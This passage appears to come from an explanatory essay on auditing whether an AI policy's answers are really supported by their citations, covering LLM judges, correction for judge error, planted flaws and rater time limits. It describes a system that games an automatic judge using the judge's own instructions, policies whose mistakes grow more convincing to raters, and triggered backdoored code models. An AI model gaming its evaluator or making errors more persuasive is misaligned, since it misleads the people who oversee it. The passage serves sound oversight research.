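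The NIST judges may not always have been right. Another person re-judged a sample of 537 disagreements between them and GPT-4o, including some where the NIST judges had seen GPT-4o's verdict before labelling the pair. On pairs from the first group, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. Some NIST judges had overlooked a supporting statement in the middle of a passage, and others seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as ignoring the end of a sentence or treating police and security specialists as the same thing. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), the longer version of the study, found that most disagreements involved partial support.

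An audit therefore needs better human judgments than a single reading of each passage provides. Re-judging only the disagreements also misses cases where GPT-4o and the NIST judge made the same mistake.

Letting the experts in an audit see the model's label first is a poor compromise, because they are supposed to be independent. When NIST judges saw GPT-4o's label first, on a separate set of topics, they agreed with it exactly 72% of the time, which was more often than when judges labelled without seeing it. Some of the increase may come from judges correcting their own oversights, but some may come from deferring to the model.

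Model judges did better at ranking whole systems. The rank correlations between GPT-4o's scores and the NIST judges' scores ran from 0.79 to 0.89, so they put about 90% to 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. The remaining errors can still be large enough to mislead a comparison of checkpoints. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) used an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, as the judge. It scored nearly every system higher than the NIST assessors did, but by very different amounts. The assessors gave one system a citation score of 0.41 and another 0.51, while the model gave them 0.68 and 0.57, which reversed their order. If training changed a policy's style in a way that raised the model judge's scores, the audit could show an improvement where people would see a decline.

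A laboratory can correct for a judge's errors if it knows how often they occur. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, tested GPT-5 Mini on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already judged. It found 81.4% of the supported pairs, and 81.5% of the pairs it called supported really were. If half the sample was supported, it must have wrongly passed about 18.5% of the unsupported pairs. Let m be the share of answers a judge passes, s the share of supported answers it passes, and u the share of unsupported ones. Then

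true share with support = (m − u) / (s − u)

A judge with these error rates would pass about 65% of the later checkpoint's answers in the example, and the formula would correctly convert this to 74%. But a five-point change in support would move the judge's raw pass rate by only about three points, so detecting it would take roughly three times as many answers. The correction also fails if training changes the judge's error rates, and checking for this requires new expert verdicts.

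Training is especially likely to change them if the judge also supplies the reward. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated something similar by giving a report-writing system the automatic judge's own instructions, so that it could discard any sentence the judge would reject. In one TREC track, this raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the variants of the system were almost indistinguishable. In another track, where people judged the citations, the team's methods scored from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks used different tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Some of the improvement may also have been real, since one member of the team found the filtered citations more faithful in an example report. Still, once the system had the judge's instructions, a score of 0.99 was clearly weak evidence that the citations supported the text.

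The auditors should therefore keep their judge out of training. Even a model from another developer may not be independent enough. When Thakur and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B re-judge the disputed pairs, it agreed with GPT-4o much more often than with the NIST judges.

Even a perfect judge would miss evidence the policy left out if it is given only the cited passage. It would have to run its own search to find that evidence, and the laboratory would then need experts to test how often the search missed something.

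### Planted flaws and extra time

A laboratory can also estimate false approval without experts by adding wrong answers with known flaws to the ones raters judge. An answer might misstate a figure from its source, cite an outdated page, or leave out a failed replication. Some should include irrelevant citations, since users seem to reward these almost as much as supporting ones. The share of planted answers that raters approve directly measures how often those flaws get past them.

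However, a fixed set of planted answers measures only the raters. Raters might approve 36% of the planted answers at both checkpoints while their approval of the policy's own unsupported answers rises from 36% to 58%. The planted answers would then show that the raters haven't become more careless, but not that the policy's mistakes have become more convincing.

The flaws that training produces may also differ from any that a developer would think to plant. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with automatic detectors. Earlier researchers had trained a model to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, and a detector that used the model's internal activity could identify the flawed programs almost perfectly. A similar detector did little better than chance on wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' own policy, whose flaws nobody had planted.

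The auditors could make planted answers more realistic by having each checkpoint defend a wrong answer to a question with a known solution. This would show whether the policy was getting better at defending mistakes, but not how often it makes them when nobody assigns it the wrong answer.

Another easy test is to vary how much time raters have. Suppose the auditors randomly give some raters three minutes per answer and others 30. At the earlier checkpoint, the extra time lowers approval from 80% to 76%, and at the later one from 88% to 78%. The drop has grown from four points to ten, which suggests that more of the later approvals depend on raters having too little time to check the evidence.

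Raters with extra time still won't find a flaw that is visible only outside the quotation, so some should also get access to the full sources. Lower approval doesn't always mean better judgment, because raters with more time may find reasons to doubt good answers. Experts could check a small sample of answers to see which ones the raters were right to reject.

Verdicts from raters and a model judge can also help the auditors decide which answers the experts should check. Suppose a checkpoint writes 2,000 answers, and raters approve 200 that the model judge finds inadequately supported. The experts check all 200 plus a random tenth of the other 1,800, or 380 answers in all. Each answer from the random tenth counts ten times, so nine false approvals in that sample give an estimate of 90 among the 1,800. The estimate is right on average even if the model judge is poor, because every answer had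 a known chance of reaching an expert. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise, since more of the raters' mistakes then fall among the 1,800 answers, of which the experts check only a tenth.
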